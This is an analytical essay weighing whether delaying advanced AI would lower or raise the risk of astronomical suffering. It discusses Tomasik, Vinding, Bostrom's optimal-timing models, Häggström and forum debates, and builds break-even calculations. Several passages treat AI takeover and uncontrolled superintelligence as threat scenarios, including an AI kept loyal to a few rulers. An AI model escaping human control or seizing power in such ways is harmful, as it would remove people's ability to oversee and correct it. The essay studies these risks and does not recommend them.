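Most of these routes lead to astronomical suffering only if digital minds can suffer. A sceptic can say that simulating pain on a computer hurts no one, just as simulating a storm makes no one wet. Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that a system far more capable than us has experiences that matter. That reply is not very convincing, because being clever is different from being able to suffer. Most people would say that a mouse can suffer and that a program that beats everyone at chess cannot.

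His view of the brain as a kind of computer gives him a better argument. If suffering consists in certain patterns of information processing, a machine with the same patterns should suffer too, whatever it is made of. But many sceptics deny this, since they think the biology matters.

Even if machines can suffer, the scale of the risk depends on what suffering requires. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, a careless AI would probably create huge numbers of suffering systems by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, such accidents would be less common. Deliberate copies of human minds would still be a concern, because they would presumably include whatever makes us suffer.

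Doubt about whether digital suffering is possible still leaves the expected amount of suffering enormous. Someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance of being possible should divide her estimate by twenty, which makes little difference to a number with more than twenty zeros. If she ignores small probabilities, however, the same doubt could lead her to dismiss most s-risks. She would still have to consider those with biological victims, such as prisoners whom a cruel regime keeps alive or animals introduced to other planets.

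Uncertainty about whether machines can suffer could also make the danger worse, because people may decide that protecting the machines is not worth the expense, as they long did with fish.

### Why it might never happen

The most general reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants the future to go badly. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also give all its inhabitants lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor answer that people often have the means to prevent suffering but do not use them. When they wrote, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. New technology can also create suffering. For example, traders used better ships to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

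These examples show that wealth and knowledge do not remove suffering by themselves, but not that suffering will grow to an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that there is reason to think s-risks very improbable, because direct evidence is lacking and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing pain.

Baumann responds to the objection that s-risks lack precedent by pointing out that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. He suspects that all the scenarios he describes may be only a small fraction of s-risks, because most are probably things nobody has thought of. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only familiar dangers are real. But s-risks that nobody can foresee are also harder to prevent, since a medieval king who knew that a terrible weapon was coming would not have known what to do about it.

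The researcher Carl Shulman gives a subtler reason for optimism. A future civilisation might devote some of its resources to producing the most intense happiness possible per unit of energy, or the most intense suffering. If people are even slightly more benevolent than malicious, there would be more of this happiness than of this suffering, and the happiness could outweigh all other suffering. This can reassure someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but not someone who thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, because the torture would still take place.

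### How likely is it?

There are few published estimates of how likely s-risks are, and most are not numerical. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, but they support this with possible mechanisms and historical parallels instead of a calculation. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the *worst* s-risks much less likely than extinction. The two claims may be compatible, because Sotala and Gloor also count futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers.

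Gloor has guessed that a future with close to the greatest possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than one in which humanity or its successors settle space but end up with much less happiness. This is not an estimate of s-risk, since a disappointing future need not contain astronomical suffering. He thinks futures in which nearly everyone suffers are very rare. Tomasik's made-up numbers are amounts of suffering, not probabilities.

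Anyone who wants a probability therefore has to estimate one, and long chains of assumptions make this difficult. If a route has five steps and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is about 3 per cent. People who take the risk seriously reply that there are several routes and any one would be enough. With five independent routes at 3 per cent each, the chance that at least one happens is about 14 per cent.

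But the routes are not independent, because they share some steps. Suppose every route shares two of its five steps, for example that digital minds can suffer and that AI-driven civilisation spreads into space. The chance that both are true is then 25 per cent. If each route's other three steps are its own and also have a 50 per cent chance each, the total comes to about 12 per cent. Adding more routes would raise the total, but never above 25 per cent.

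All of this depends on the invented 50 per cent. With 20 per cent for every step, the same calculation gives a total of about 0.16 per cent, roughly 75 times lower. A suffering-focused person could reasonably start from either figure, and she would be wise to check whether she reaches the same verdict on a delay with both.

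## Whether a delay would make such outcomes less likely

Even a large risk of astronomical suffering is a reason to delay AI only if the delay would lower that risk. Many supporters of delay assume it would, because people usually do dangerous things better when they aren't in a hurry. Suffering-focused writers are less confident. Tomasik has made a detailed case for slowing down, but he has also supplied several of the best arguments against it, and his estimates of the long-term effect are close to fifty-fifty.

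### How extra time could help

Tomasik warns in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* that in an arms race to build the most powerful AI, each team has to produce something that can win, even if it is much worse than what the team would ideally want. Precautions against suffering are easy to leave out. For example, to keep an AI from running simulations whose inhabitants suffer, its designers would have to work out beforehand which simulations could be sentient. A team that stopped to do this might lose to one that didn't.

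A slower race would also leave time for people with different values to compromise. Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that wants to leave the land untouched and one that wants to develop it. If they fight, the winner will ignore whatever the loser cared about. If they agree on modest development with safeguards for nature, both can expect to do better than by fighting.

People who give priority to suffering are a minority, so they would probably lose a fight over what AI should value. But others may have to give up very little to grant some of what they want. For example, a majority that hopes to fill the galaxy with happy people could readily agree that the robots building the cities should not feel pain. Somebody has to propose such a bargain and work out how to enforce it, which is unlikely to happen while everyone is racing to build AI.

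Tomasik's third argument is that a slower world might be wiser by the time it reached a given level of technology. He asks us to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so quickly that they were on the verge of building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but not by as much as ours did over the following centuries. They would have made worse decisions about AI than we would, because they would have had less understanding, cruder philosophy, and worse political structures and social norms. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

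The argument can hold even if moral progress is slower in a slow-growing world. Suppose that AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, and that halving the growth rate doubles the time this takes. If slower growth also reduces moral progress per year by a third, people still make a third more progress before AI arrives (2 × 2/3 = 4/3). In this model, halving growth reduces total moral progress before AI only if it cuts the yearly rate of progress by more than half.

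### Tomasik's doubts

The result changes if AI arrives once the world's cumulative output reaches a certain level, even if the economy isn't growing. If moral progress stopped whenever growth did, a stagnant world would eventually reach that level with the values it started with, so faster growth would be better. Tomasik calls this assumption about moral progress obviously unrealistic, but the example shows that his conclusion depends on what determines when AI arrives.

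Tomasik also considers that present conditions may be unusually good. If the world waits, the United States and China might enter another Cold War, which would give their governments strong reasons to race to build AI. Faster economic growth could help prevent such a war by increasing trade. He cites Carl Shulman's observation that prosperity and rising incomes go together with stable democracy, liberal values and peace.

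These worries apply more to slowing the whole economy than to slowing AI alone. Shulman himself pointed out that AI progress may be only loosely connected to economic growth, and a war could shrink the economy while governments spent heavily on military AI. An agreement between the superpowers to delay AI might even improve relations between them, though the delay would still postpone whatever growth AI would have brought.

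A more basic problem is that wisdom does not help everyone equally. If both tribes had stayed ignorant, nobody could have developed the land, and it would have stayed untouched, as one tribe wanted. Someone who expects space settlement to increase suffering is in a similar position to that tribe, because a more stable and capable civilisation is more likely to settle space.

Tomasik illustrates this with shelters that would help civilisation recover from a disaster. Suppose ten people promote the shelters, one person opposes them, and the effect depends on the difference, which is nine. If education increases both groups a hundredfold, the difference becomes 900, although the ratio between them stays the same. Tomasik hopes that cases like this are exceptions. A delay that gave everyone more time to prepare for space settlement might be another such case.

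Tomasik's overall view is less favourable to delay than his essay suggests. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he puts the probability that faster technological innovation increases suffering in the far future at 50 per cent, and the probability that faster economic growth does so at 47 per cent. He describes most of the numbers in this list as quick intuitive guesses, and these two concern technology and growth in general. In the essay he is more definite that it is probably harmful to accelerate progress in computer hardware speed or research aimed at making machines conscious.

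### Human-controlled and uncontrolled AI

Most advocates of a pause want to give people a better chance of keeping control of AI. Vinding objects in *Thoughts on AI pause* that they tend to treat human control as the good outcome and loss of control as the bad one. People who kept control could still exploit digital minds, torment their enemies or fight each other with the AI's help. Vinding points to the philosophical literature on human moral failings, and to competitive pressures that would probably exist whoever was in charge. He thinks it is unclear which outcome carries the greater s-risk.

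As evidence that the question is open, he quotes Tomasik's 52 per cent credence that human-controlled AI would in expectation result in less suffering than uncontrolled AI. The figure comes from the same list of quick guesses. It means that Tomasik is almost evenly split on which future would contain less suffering, but the difference between them could still be large.

Other people are more confident, and some of their views count against a pause. In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives only 5 per cent to nearly the same claim, judged by what he would believe after thinking about it for another ten years. He reasons that uncontrolled AI would probably lead to no suffering, whereas human-controlled AI would lead to some. If he is right, a delay that helped people keep control would increase suffering, although it might be very good for other reasons.

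His reason fails if an uncontrolled AI would create large numbers of minds that can suffer. In a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Toby Tremlett introduced in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), William MacAskill put the chance of there being many conscious AIs after an AI takeover at 80 per cent or more. Conscious AIs might not suffer, but it would be rash to assume that none would.

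A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *h* be the probability that people keep control, *p* the probability of astronomical suffering if they do, and *q* the probability if they don't. The total risk is *hp* + (1 − *h*)*q*. The table uses invented numbers, with *p* slightly higher than *q*.

| Effect of the delay | *h* | *p* | *q* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
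| People are more likely to keep control | 60% | 3% | 2% | 2.6% |
| People in control have better values | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| More groups compete to build AI | 50% | 4% | 3% | 3.5% |

Increasing the chance of human control by ten percentage points raises the total by only a tenth of a point here. If *p* were 2 per cent and *q* 3 per cent, the same change would lower the total by a tenth of a point. Better values and competition both make a larger difference in this example.

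Someone who is sure that uncontrolled AI is much worse will get a different answer. If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, the extra ten points of control cut the total from 5.5 to 4.6 per cent. So a suffering-focused person can support a delay simply because it would help people keep control. But she needs a reason to think that *q* is much larger than *p*, and the usual one, that losing control could mean extinction, is not enough.

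A delay could also be too short. If the risk of a near miss peaks midway through safety research, two years of work might take researchers from a less dangerous state to the most dangerous one, and getting past it might take far longer. Holden Karnofsky writes in *We're Not Ready* that even decades might not be enough to prepare for transformative AI, because nobody can say when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment will come. He would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, but he is less sure about a partial one.

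Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, and thinks a reasonable person could conclude that it is worthwhile. But he thinks it is highly uncertain, on nearly any impartial moral view, whether any realistic pause would be good overall, and he finds most advocates overconfident. His argument about human control is a good reason not to count control as a benefit in itself, but delay could still help, because people could also use the time to improve what they would do with control. He says little about how likely they are to do so.

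### Who would gain ground

A partial pause is risky because the people who stop are probably the more careful ones. Tomasik warns that if the rest of society slowed down to think while those pursuing fast breakthroughs kept going, cautious people would be less likely to win the race. A leading developer that slows down alone also uses up its lead, and may have no time left for caution when its systems become dangerous.

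He considers what would happen if the United States slowed its technology and China did not. He thinks it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, since China currently cares less about animal welfare and has a more authoritarian government. But he guesses that this matters much less than the pace of technology worldwide, because most civilian technology spreads across borders and China could reach American levels of humane concern within a few decades. He thinks the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so slowing American military technology would put less pressure on other countries.

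That reply is plausible for technology in general but weaker for AI that could lock in its makers' values. If a less scrupulous government built the first dominant system, it might not matter that its citizens would have become more humane thirty years later.

Even if every current leader stopped, others could catch up. Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group Pause AI, argued about this with a sceptic during the 2025 debate. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, had started the thread by saying that he saw no benefit in creating happy people for their own sake, so he cared more about how well our descendants would live than about ensuring that they existed. Colbourn replied that a global moratorium on superintelligence would serve both aims by preventing extinction and s-risks from AI, and by leaving time to ensure that people did not take factory farming into space.

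The sceptic replied that a pause might give more groups time to build advanced AI and so make conflict between powerful systems more likely. Colbourn said a pause that allowed this wouldn't be a proper one. He wants a worldwide taboo strong enough that as few people would work on such AI as now work on eugenics. The sceptic pointed out that groups could still study existing research and build power stations and data centres, so that they would be ready when the pause ended. Colbourn thought the pause would end only when there was a global consensus to accept the remaining risk.

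The sceptic asked whether a country could simply opt out, and whether we should trust a global consensus to judge s-risks correctly. Colbourn believed that enforcement could work if the superpowers agreed. He conceded that we shouldn't trust a global consensus to judge correctly, but thought it far better than the present situation.

Colbourn is right that the taboo he describes would largely prevent rivals from catching up. But someone who campaigns for it may get a weaker agreement, and has to consider the effects of that too. The doubt about consensus is also serious. Most governments would probably ask whether AI was likely to kill their citizens, and they could agree that it was not while hardly considering animals or digital minds.

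Colbourn also disputes Vinding's view that avoiding terrible AI-controlled outcomes is about as urgent as avoiding terrible human-controlled ones. He thinks s-risks from superintelligence are probably much larger, because superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity. That is a reason never to build it, but little reason to delay it, because people who controlled a superintelligence after the delay would have the same power.

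Colbourn's expectations about AI are also hard to reconcile with his concern about s-risks. Elsewhere in the debate, he said that he expected a single superintelligence to take over and that it would not be conscious. An AI with no rivals would have nobody to threaten or fight. It could still cause suffering by creating conscious minds, but Colbourn would need to explain why he expected it to.

### Stored-up computing power

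During a delay, chips would keep getting cheaper unless the agreement also covered hardware. When the delay ended, developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had built up. Bostrom calls such a surplus of hardware over software a "computing overhang", and Tomasik lists it among the reasons not to accelerate hardware. An abrupt jump in capability would leave less time to notice that an AI had bad values, and cheap hardware would let more groups compete to build AI, including extreme ones.

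The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a given budget buys 1.6 to 2 times as much computing after two years, but 100 to 1,000 times as much after twenty.

Better algorithms would add to the jump if research on them continued. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If that applied to advanced AI, developers would be able to do 10 to 13 times as much with the same money after a two-year ban on large training runs. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit on training runs in stages, provided that everyone complied.

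Some people conclude from the worry about computing overhang that we should build AI sooner, while hardware is still limited and mistakes are less dangerous. Tomasik describes a similar argument by Steve Grand, who defended trying to create simple conscious machines partly because they would make people ask difficult questions. Tomasik and Bostrom distrust such reasoning because it can justify any speed. One can always argue for slowing a technology down to allow more reflection, or for speeding it up so that people take the danger seriously while it is small. The worry about overhang is more specific, since one can check how much hardware there is and who owns it.

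### The danger of enforcement

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose opposes even a successful global moratorium because she thinks the world government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. If she is right, a moratorium would also raise the s-risk from cruel or fanatical rulers.

The danger is probably small for a two-year agreement. Large training runs need large data centres, so inspectors could concentrate on those and leave everyone else alone. A moratorium lasting decades would be much harder to enforce like this. Even if restrictions on chips made computing ten times as expensive, falling costs would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years, and inspectors would eventually have to watch far more people.

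Short pauses can also become long ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Somebody who supports a two-year slowdown should allow for it lasting much longer.

### Does time improve people's values?

Tomasik thinks history has moved almost steadily towards better understanding, institutions and social norms. The treatment of animals does not fit this view easily. Concern for them has grown in recent decades and produced new welfare laws, but factory farming has grown too.

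Which trend matters more depends on how AI systems acquire their values. If developers write down the principles that thoughtful people profess, growing concern for animals should help. If AI learns from what people do, or serves whoever pays for it, the growth of factory farming matters more. The language models that recognised discrimination against animals but often justified harm to farmed ones seem to have learned from both what people profess and what they do.

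OscarD, a forum user who took part in the 2025 debate, suggested that factory farming persists because ending it would require people to give something up, and because they avoid condemning what they eat. He expects people to look back on today's treatment of animals as terrible once almost nobody eats them. Tomasik is mildly hopeful too, and sees a 60 per cent chance that by 2100 most people will regard factory farming as a great evil of the past. He sees only a 15 per cent chance that wild-animal suffering will become a mainstream moral issue by then, which is discouraging if settlers might one day stock other planets with wildlife.

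If OscarD is right, though, moral progress depends more on cheap alternatives to meat than on time. Delaying an AI that would help to invent them could also delay the change in attitudes. Ideally, the alternatives would come first, then the change in attitudes, and only then an AI powerful enough to make those attitudes permanent.

St Jules expects people's values to converge on the idea that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when the sacrifice is small enough. That would be enough to give a future civilisation's robots painless minds if such minds worked just as well, but it would not protect anyone whose suffering was profitable. MacAskill is sceptical that people will come to agree on the right values and be motivated to act on them. Tremlett raises the possibility that the ideologies that win over time are those that tell their followers to reject all others and convert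 everybody else. In that case, people might come to agree more during a delay without becoming kinder.

Society changes slowly in either direction. The European Union's ban on battery cages took effect thirteen years after the EU agreed to it. Tomasik's medieval builders missed several centuries of moral progress, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of a two-year delay. If the share of people who object to factory farming rose by half a percentage point a year, a two-year delay would add one point.

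A short delay could matter more by giving time to the small number of people who decide what AI systems should value. In two years, they could rewrite a company's principles several times, consult people who disagree with them, and test whether the models follow the new version. Suffering-focused people have a realistic chance of influencing that work, though they would have to avoid making a near miss worse. But the work may not require a delay, since a company could do it while development continues. A company that pauses may also spend the whole time on something else.

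### What a delay would have to achieve

For a delay to have a good chance of lowering s-risk, it would have to meet these conditions:

1. It slows everyone who could plausibly take the lead, or at least does not give the lead to people who care less about suffering.
2. People use some of the time to decide what AI should value, to protect digital minds and to prevent conflict between AI systems. Work on keeping control is enough only if uncontrolled AI is much the worse of the two futures.
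3. The improvements last until lock-in. Mogensen warned in the 2025 debate that attempts to improve values and institutions may simply wash out over time unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that even a change that is not permanent could help to decide a later lock-in, and gave rules on digital rights and space as examples.
4. It ends gradually, with limits on computing power and an agreement that still holds when development resumes.
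5. Its enforcement does not create a power that a cruel or fanatical government could take over.

A pause of a few weeks for a company to repair its security may prevent an accident, but it usually fails the first condition and does nothing about the second. An open-ended moratorium would leave the most time for work on values, but it would also be the hardest to enforce safely and could end in the most sudden jump in AI capabilities.

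The two-year slowdown could meet all five conditions if the agreement covered the right countries and ended the slowdown gradually, though meeting the second would also depend on what the developers did with the time. Before supporting the slowdown, a suffering-focused person could therefore ask them to publish the values they intend to give their systems, pay for research on which machines can suffer, and let outsiders check both. If they refused, she would have to rely on better control alone lowering the risk, and Tomasik puts the chance of that only slightly above one half.

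## Comparing the two sides in one calculation

Gloor uses a thought experiment to explain why people who prioritise suffering should usually try to prevent terrible futures rather than perfect tolerable ones. Suppose that in 10 per cent of possible futures the world stays much as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms confined to Earth. In another 10 per cent, civilisation spreads through space and creates vast numbers of beings who suffer, a tenth of them severely or unbearably. One project would turn every future that resembles today into a paradise. Another would cut the share of terrible futures from 10 to 9 per cent, replacing the ones it prevented with futures like today.

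Gloor doesn't say how much suffering each future contains, but on fairly modest assumptions, reducing the risk of a terrible future averts far more suffering than creating paradise. If a future like today's contains 1 unit of suffering and a terrible one contains 1,000, creating paradise averts 0.1 units in expectation (10 per cent of 1), while cutting the risk of a terrible future by one percentage point averts about 10 (1 per cent of 999). The two projects would avert about the same amount if the cut were only a hundredth of a percentage point.

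We can't apply this directly to a delay, because Gloor assumes that the rival project works. His paradise project also ends ongoing suffering for good, whereas a delay normally changes only when that suffering ends. If today's world would otherwise last 1,000 years, postponing paradise by two years adds only one five-hundredth as much suffering as losing paradise altogether would. This calculation doesn't hold if the delay becomes permanent.

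### The break-even model

A simple model can put both sides of the decision in the same unit, a year of present suffering. It is only an illustration, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it. As before, a delay of *D* years prolongs *D* × *R* × *S*, where *R* is the relievable share and *S* is the suffering in a year. Let *A* be the size of the astronomical suffering, measured in years of present suffering, and let *F* be the fall in its probability that the delay brings about. The delay reduces expected suffering if

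*F* × *A* × *S* > *D* × *R* × *S*

*S* appears on both sides and cancels out. The break-even risk reduction is therefore

*D* × *R* / *A*

If the relievable share is 0.2, which lies between the low and high estimates for both people and farmed animals, the two-year slowdown prolongs 0.4 years' worth of present suffering. If the bad outcome is as large as 100 years of present suffering, the delay has to cut its probability by 0.4 percentage points to offset this. If it is as large as a million years, a cut of 0.00004 percentage points, or one chance in 2.5 million, is enough.

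| Relievable share | *A* = 100 years | *A* = 10,000 years | *A* = 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 points | 0.0004 points | 0.000004 points |
| 0.2 | 0.4 points | 0.004 points | 0.00004 points |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 0.01 points | 0.0001 points |

The result depends far more on the size of the catastrophe, *A*, than on the relievable share, *R*. Years of research on how much AI could do for the sick might narrow the range of *R* from twenty-fivefold to twofold, but reasonable people could still disagree about *A* by a factor of a million.

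If the catastrophe would equal 100 years of present suffering, the case for the two-year slowdown depends on the starting estimate of the risk of astronomical suffering. At the lower estimate, 0.16 per cent, the slowdown would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk entirely. At the higher estimate, about 12 per cent, it would have to remove a thirtieth of the risk, which is demanding but conceivable. If the catastrophe would equal a million years of present suffering, the starting estimate hardly matters, because removing a four-thousandth of even the smaller risk would be enough.

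*F* is an average over all the effects the delay might have on the risk, including raising it. Suppose there is a 52 per cent chance that the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 48 per cent chance that it raises it by one. Then *F* is 0.04 percentage points, which is a tenth of what is needed to justify the slowdown when *A* is 100, but ten times what is needed when *A* is 10,000.

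Someone who counts animal suffering has to count it on both sides of the comparison. If she gives a broiler chicken's day of disabling pain the same weight as a patient's day of serious suffering, present suffering is about thirty times larger than it is for people alone. A catastrophe with a fixed number of victims then equals a thirtieth as many years of present suffering. If AI could relieve the same share of this larger total, a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by thirty times as much to be justified. Concern for chickens can therefore make a delay harder to justify, but it makes a delay easier to justify if AI would expand chicken farming.

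Strict negative utilitarians can use the model as it stands. A weak negative utilitarian should also count, at a discounted weight, the happiness that people miss while waiting and any happiness that a delay puts at risk later. Someone who accepts a threshold like Crisp's should count only agony in *S*, *R* and *A*.

### When the two effects point the same way

There is nothing to weigh if a delay does good in the short term and the long term, or harm in both.

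| | The delay lowers the risk of astronomical suffering | The delay raises that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI would relieve ongoing suffering (*R* above zero) | Support the delay if the fall in risk exceeds the break-even figure | Oppose it |
| AI would add to ongoing suffering (*R* below zero) | Support it | Support it only if the suffering it spares outweighs the added risk |

In the last case, the same formula gives the largest increase in risk that the delay could justify. If AI would permanently add a fifth to present suffering, a two-year delay would prevent 0.4 years' worth of suffering at the present level. If a catastrophe would cause 100 years' worth, the delay could raise the risk by up to 0.4 percentage points and still be worthwhile. If the catastrophe would cause a million years' worth, almost any increase in risk would be too much.

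If AI would make chicken cheap and plentiful, that may be a good reason for delay, but a slightly more dangerous arms race afterwards could easily outweigh it.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but counts years of life instead of suffering. He likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The patient may die during the surgery, but she will certainly die before long without it.

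His simplest model has only two options, launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

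This is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years, and would drop to 33 per cent if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would follow if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, which would not justify much risk. That is an extreme case, but a cheap treatment can exist for decades without reaching most of the people who need it, as morphine has.

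In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying in that year. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
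| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research makes hardly any progress, there is usually little point in waiting for it. If it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long waits are best when the rate of progress is in between and the risk is high. The risk can still be high at the best launch date. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is after eight months, when there is still a chance of about 19 per cent that everyone dies.

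Some of Bostrom's refinements lengthen the wait, and others shorten it. Discounting future years of life at 3 per cent a year extends those eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that people hope to gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to zero.

He also distinguishes delay before anyone can build such a system from delay between building it and releasing it. Researchers would probably learn much faster once they had the real system to examine, so he favours building it quickly and releasing it slowly ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In one of his scenarios the risk falls by 10 per cent a year for five years, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for a few months, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best pause before release is under four months, and if it is 50 per cent, about 16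 months.

If he is right, two years are worth more just before deployment than earlier. For a suffering-focused person this is only partly true. Researchers with access to the finished system could test whether it mistreats simulated minds or makes threats. But they couldn't learn from it what a rival's system would do or whether the people in charge were cruel. Laws to protect digital minds would also probably take longer than four months to pass.

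Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay further. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them would die before the odds improved. People in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average.

He considers the counterargument that someone who has lived to about seventy has already had a full life. This would favour the young, who have time to wait. He replies that extra years seem worth little at that age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, most old people value extra years. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

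### When failure means suffering

Bostrom's models assume that a failed launch kills everyone and that life has positive quality both before launch and after a successful one, so nobody can end up in a condition worse than death. He also leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, which include digital minds with moral status. He thinks these matter, but wants to analyse the simpler issues first. He mentions animal suffering in his introduction, but includes only human lives in the models.

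These simplifications are reasonable for his purpose, but they remove nearly everything a suffering-focused person would weigh on one side of the decision, since most routes to astronomical suffering involve digital minds that don't exist yet.

Even if we count only people alive today, the results change a great deal when failure can cause suffering as well as death. If a failed launch would kill everyone, launching is better than never launching as long as the probability of failure is below 97 per cent. If failure would instead trap people for 1,400 years in a state as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold falls to 49 per cent. It falls to 9 per cent if the state is ten times as bad as that, and to just under 1 per cent if it is a hundred times as bad. Most failures would probably just kill people. But if even one failure in ten led to the hundredfold case and the rest to death, the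 threshold would still be 9 per cent.

Bostrom's conclusion about the worst off depends on the same assumption. Someone with terminal cancer has little to lose if failure means dying a few months early, but as much to lose as anyone if it could mean torment.

Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the possibility of fates worse than death. One imagined an AI that stays loyal to a few powerful people and helps them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another suggested that Bostrom had deliberately set such outcomes aside as arcane. A third answered that fates worse than death happen every day, and that a technology able to repair any body could also keep victims alive to suffer. This is a good reply because Bostrom's hopes for medicine depend on that kind of control over the body.

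A commenter with suffering-focused views noted that pessimism about humanity may also lead people to opposite conclusions. If civilisation is already failing, someone who thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome may want to gamble on superintelligence, because there is less to lose. The commenter understood the temptation but thought a badly run civilisation was even less fit to launch AI, since an incompetent launch might produce something worse than extinction.

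Another reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 per cent. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. Life expectancy changes so slowly around the best date that even a mild concern for anyone outside the model can move the date by a decade. A mild concern about astronomical suffering could do the same if waiting reduced that suffering.

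### How long to wait

Bostrom's method also works for suffering. If the risk of astronomical suffering falls steadily with time, it makes sense to wait until another year would avert less expected suffering than it prolongs. In the notation of the break-even model, another year of delay prolongs *R* years' worth of present suffering and averts expected suffering equal to that year's fall in risk multiplied by *A*.

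Suppthe relievable share is 0.2 and the risk starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If the catastrophe would equal 100 years of suffering at the present level, the best delay is about nine years, which lowers the risk to 1.9 per cent. If it would equal a million years, the best delay is about 97 years. Making the catastrophe 10,000 times larger makes the best delay only about ten times longer, because each extra year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the reduction gets smaller every year.

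If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, no delay is worthwhile for the smaller catastrophe. The risk would drop by 0.05 percentage points in the first year, but it would have to drop by 0.2 points to make up for the suffering that the delay prolongs. An advocate of delay who expects a relatively small catastrophe therefore needs evidence of quite rapid progress on work that reduces suffering, rather than on safety in general.

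The 97-year estimate shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. Research rarely progresses steadily for a century, and researchers usually solve the easiest problems first. The relievable share would probably also shrink over such a long delay, which would make waiting less harmful.

### A delay that never ends

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people who set the date would also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group could have its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this if several countries could build the system, but a single international authority might postpone it indefinitely.

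Even a small chance that a slowdown becomes permanent can matter more than the planned delay. Suppose a two-year slowdown has a 1 per cent chance of never ending, and that without AI ongoing suffering would continue for another 1,000 years. With a relievable share of 0.2, the risk of permanence adds an expected two years' worth of present suffering, five times the 0.4 years' worth added by the planned delay.

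A permanent ban would also prevent an AI catastrophe involving astronomical suffering, for as long as the ban held. If the risk of that catastrophe is 5 per cent, then on the same numbers the ban would, in expectation, prevent more suffering than it prolonged if the catastrophe involved more than 4,000 years' worth of suffering at the present rate. So someone who expects a vast catastrophe has less reason to fear a permanent ban than someone who expects a limited one. She should fear a ban that collapses after a century, because the world would go a hundred years without relief and might still suffer the catastrophe.

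### Häggström's criticism

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper for encouraging people to rush. He is struck that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, now counts only those alive today. Bostrom says he is leaving the wider perspective for later. Häggström calls that statement a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown any reckless policies readers might take from the paper. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if they may never get the chance to publish the rest.

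Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That caveat is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a weaker defence of his comparison with life-saving surgery, which is memorable enough that people will repeat it without the assumptions.

Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being but mostly ignore what they want. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

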